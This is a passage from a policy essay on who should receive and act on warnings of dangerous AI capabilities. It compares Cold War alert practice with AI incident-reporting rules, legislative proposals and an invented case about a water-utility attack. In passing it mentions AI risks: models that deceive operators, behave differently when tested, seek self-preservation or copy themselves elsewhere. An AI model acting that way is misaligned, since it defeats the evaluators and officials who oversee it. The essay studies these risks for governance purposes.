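| Federal testing, including CAISI | Developers may offer access | The NSA and other agencies, up to 30 days before release to partners | Designation as a covered model, but no power under the June order to block release | The NSA director decides which models are covered; no duty to act on the result |
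| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody has to | Clayton, then Trump and Wiles; no deadline | No powers announced | No duty announced |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Each other; no published deadline | Only what each government can order at home | No published duty |
| British Cabinet committee | No published rule | Burnham and other ministers; no published deadline | Government action within existing law | No published duty |

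Only the European alert procedure combines real powers over a company with a duty to decide whether to use them. The AI Office has the same powers when a company reports an incident, but it does not have to decide whether to use them. California and New York require companies to report but give the offices that receive the reports little authority to respond. The federal testing framework does not even require companies to report.

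In the United States, an AI company may have to warn a state government, but the power to respond lies with the federal government. California's emergency office, which would receive the report, cannot restrict the company's model. The president is the most likely person to try, but the company has no general duty to tell him. California may forward the report to Washington, and Clayton could take it to Trump the same day, but each step depends on an official choosing to take it. SB 53 also allows the company to wait up to 15 days before reporting to California.

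## What Cold War practice suggests for AI warnings, and where the comparison fails

Several writers have proposed ways to get AI warnings to someone who can act on them, and some borrow directly from Cold War practice. The older proposals mostly add an office to collect and pass on warnings, while the newer ones give more detail on what the recipient would do.

### Proposals for an AI warning system

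Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked at the US National Security Council, wanted a National Warning Office in the White House to look for coming disasters on behalf of all the agencies. They had studied experts whom officials ignored, including before the invasion of Kuwait, and AI was one of seven future dangers they examined. *Warnings*, Garber's (2017) review of their book, lists some of the reasons they found why the experts were ignored, including three that apply to AI: the event had never happened before, officials could not follow the technical evidence, or so many people shared responsibility that each could leave the matter to another.

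Garber objected that the book gave no guidance on ranking such dangers against threats from hostile states, which already take up most of officials' time. The office would also have been just another source of warnings. Charles Allen held a similar post in 1990, and working in the White House would have given him better access, but nobody would have been required to respond to him.

Two proposals from 2024 dealt only with AI. One, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), recommended a federal unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In one of its scenarios, a company uses a new model to speed up its own research until nobody can control the process. Some employees are alarmed early on but do not know whom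 in the government to call.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a single federal coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities from companies and outside researchers. The coordinator would pass the serious reports to "defender" agencies before the public learned of them. The paper found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive their operators.

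Neither plan took full effect. The disclosure proposal built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Congress has not appointed a coordinator. The voluntary clearinghouse in Trump's June 2026 order resembles a coordinator, but only for software flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord of September 2026 encouraged other companies to do something similar.

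Later studies focused on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. China had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

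The closest thing to an alert system is in Gruetzemacher (2026), *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It sorts incidents into three classes by the measures they justify:

- **Class 0:** closer monitoring, or isolating a system within a single data centre.
- **Class 1:** shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network.
- **Class 2:** shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, at a likely cost to billions of people.

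If a system is working against its operators, officials would climb these steps deliberately, with each step authorised by more senior people. Gruetzemacher takes this idea from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. If the trouble is accidental, such as many systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers would intervene, like the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall steeply.

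### Amodei's outline and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

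The government could also block a model's release and its training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's condition that a well-defined process should prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so weak.

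David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to their own advantage. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, to government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

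Sacks's point about costs is strong against a law that covers every model and much weaker against one limited to the few companies at the frontier. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works mainly after the harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

### Which practices transfer

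The Cold War practice of naming a recipient for warnings is easy to copy on paper, but it is hard to find one who accepts the job. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on two television programmes that AI companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Politico summed up his position as leaving that responsibility with the companies, not Congress. A president could immediately name an official to receive warnings, but only a law could reliably give that official power over a private company.

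Cold War alert levels are a useful model for the milder responses to an AI warning. Isolating a model in one data centre causes little disruption and can be reversed, like recalling bomber crews from leave. Shutting down a power grid would do serious and lasting harm. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases with extremely high-confidence verification, but admits that such confidence may not come quickly. The paper's more practical suggestion is to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown in advance. A false alarm would then do less harm, so a leader should act at a lower probability that the threat is real.

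A government can delegate only authority that it has. In June 2026 a British MP told Parliament that ministers had no power to shut down a dangerous data centre, and proposed giving them that power, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Companies can delegate more freely, for instance by letting the engineer on duty stop an experiment without asking a manager. Automatic circuit-breakers go further because they act without a human decision. Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, but suggests that operators may need standing instructions in case nobody in charge can be reached. President Eisenhower's secret authorisations to his commanders met the same need and carried a similar risk of error.

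Requiring replies to AI warnings would add little work. Robert Gates's 1992 rule on written answers bound only the intelligence agencies. An AI rule could also bind the officials able to act on a warning, provided that they did not receive too many reports. An official with hundreds to answer would soon resort to form letters. Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure* thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might therefore report everything to avoid liability, or hold back if they were unsure of legal protection.

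Exercises are the Cold War practice that transfers best to AI, because people can rehearse a response without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Britain's War Book set out what each department would do if war came, and its planners assumed that newcomers could operate it. Mason (2026) recounts in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that a Home Office official found in 1939 that they could not. An AI exercise might reveal that nobody at a company answers the phone on Sundays, or that government lawyers disagree about whether the government may order a shutdown. Companies would have to take part, since they would carry out most of the measures.

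### Where the comparison fails

Cold War analysts could base their indicator lists on how armies had prepared for earlier wars, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Researchers have identified some warning signs, including deception and attempts at self-preservation, but Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Soviet commanders hid their preparations too, but a division seen on the border was direct evidence of military strength, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognised the test.

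The companies also control the evidence. A U-2 could photograph Cuba without Castro's permission, but an evaluator can test a model only if the company grants access. Analysts who warned of a Soviet attack did not have to pay for the mobilisation, whereas an AI company that reports a dangerous model may lose weeks of sales and its lead over rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company has reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result will block a release, so requiring companies to report dangerous results is of little use unless they are also required to test.

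The companies' interests also make their warnings easy to dismiss. Officials discounted John McCone's suspicions about Cuba partly because he wanted an invasion. Amodei warns about an industry from which his company profits. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October 2026. The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which outside evaluators at Anthropic cannot do. A company's conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else confirm its warning, but not to ignore it.

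American and Soviet officials knew roughly what a nuclear attack would be, but experts on AI disagree about what the danger is as well as how likely it is. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks of AI very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Sacks said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. An official who asked all three which warning signs to look for would get a different answer from each.

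No one has tested the larger responses either. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* and describe the effectiveness of the available legal and policy measures as uncertain. Delaying a release is much simpler than recovering a model that has copied itself elsewhere. But a delay in one country could help foreign competitors, whereas a country that goes on military alert does not usually lose customers to its allies.

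### A dangerous capability three weeks before release

In this invented case, an outside evaluator at a Californian company is testing a model that the company plans to release in 21 days. In three of twenty trials, the model writes a working attack on a simulation of the control software that many water utilities use. The evaluator estimates a 10% chance that the attack would work on real plants. The model has not harmed or deceived anyone, and a rival company expects to release a similar one within weeks.

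In the second version of the case, Congress has named the secretary of commerce as the official who must decide, with the deputy secretary as substitute. A duty officer holds delegated authority to delay a release for five days.

| Time after the finding | Present arrangements | With an obligated decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The evaluator tells the company's safety staff | The evaluator tells the company and the federal duty officer |
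| 24 hours | The company starts to repeat the test | The written report is due; the duty officer delays the release and restricts the model to testing |
| Day 3 | The company may offer the model to federal testers | A second team finishes repeating the test, and the company sends its own assessment |
| Day 5 | No outside decision is due | The secretary must sign a decision to allow the release or extend the delay by 14 days |
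| Day 6 | No outside decision is due | If the secretary has not decided, the deputy must do so before the duty officer's order expires |
| Day 19 | Federal testers may have raised concerns, but cannot block the release | An extension signed on day 5 ends, unless the secretary renews it on new evidence |
| Day 21 | The company releases the model or waits, as it chooses | The company may release the model unless a renewed order is in force |

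Under current rules, the finding probably does not count as a critical safety incident in California, so the 15-day deadline would not apply. The company's next quarterly summary of risks from internal use might mention it, but perhaps only after the release. In Europe, if the scientific panel somehow learned of the finding and voted for an alert by day 7, the AI Office could take until day 21 to decide what to do.

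A responsible company might still delay the release and call the government on the first day. Something similar happened when Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would need impractical amounts of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. This response depended on a company choosing to share its finding and on specialists organising themselves afterwards.

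In the second chain, someone who does not profit from the release signs a decision by day 6. This chain also lets the response grow with the evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a two-week delay does one unit of harm, a six-month ban does 13, and either would prevent 40 units if the attack is real. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 1/40, or 2.5%, and the ban if it is above 13/40, or about 33%. At 10%, the secretary should order the delay and not the ban. If the second team breaks into a copy of a real plant and the estimate rises to 50%, a ban becomes worthwhile, unless a shorter delay would leave enough time to repair the software.

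The official could still decide badly, and the evaluator could miss the attack. The chain would also start too late for a danger that arose during training, before anyone tested the finished model. Amodei's proposal for risk assessments before training is meant for such cases.

### The case against an obligated decision-maker

Acting on a 10% chance of serious harm would mean many needless delays. Each would hold back one company while its rivals carried on, and after several the secretary might stop believing evaluators. Short orders that expire automatically limit this damage. Compensating companies for delays that proved needless might make them more willing to report, but it could also tempt them to report weak findings about models already behind schedule.

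Concentrated power is a more serious objection. An official who can stop a company from training or releasing models can decide which companies succeed. He might punish one whose executives had criticised the president, or clear a donor's model and hold up a competitor's. The evidence would often be secret, because publishing details of an attack could help someone carry it out. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell caution from favouritism. Elections add a temptation to withhold information, as they did when President Kennedy wanted news of Soviet bombers in Cuba held back.

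One answer is to limit the power to emergencies. A draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers in October would have restricted government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics complained that the bill let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Such a limit would make the power harder to misuse, but an official who had to wait until a risk was imminent would be acting on tactical warning and could not use the weeks that an early finding provides.

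A Senate draft reported in September would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding state laws would spare companies from conflicting rules, but it would leave nobody else to act if the federal official refused to. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, which would provide a second chance to act but create more paperwork.

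Most of these objections concern the power to block a model, and apply much less to a duty to answer a warning. An official who must reply within five days may reply that no action is needed. If the official had no other power, the duty would change little in the water-plant case, since the company could ignore the answer. A power to delay a release for two weeks, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, would be enough in that case and would be hard to abuse for long. The government could publish its reasons once the utilities had repaired their software, so that voters could judge the secretary on more than the few dozen pages Israelis received in 1974.
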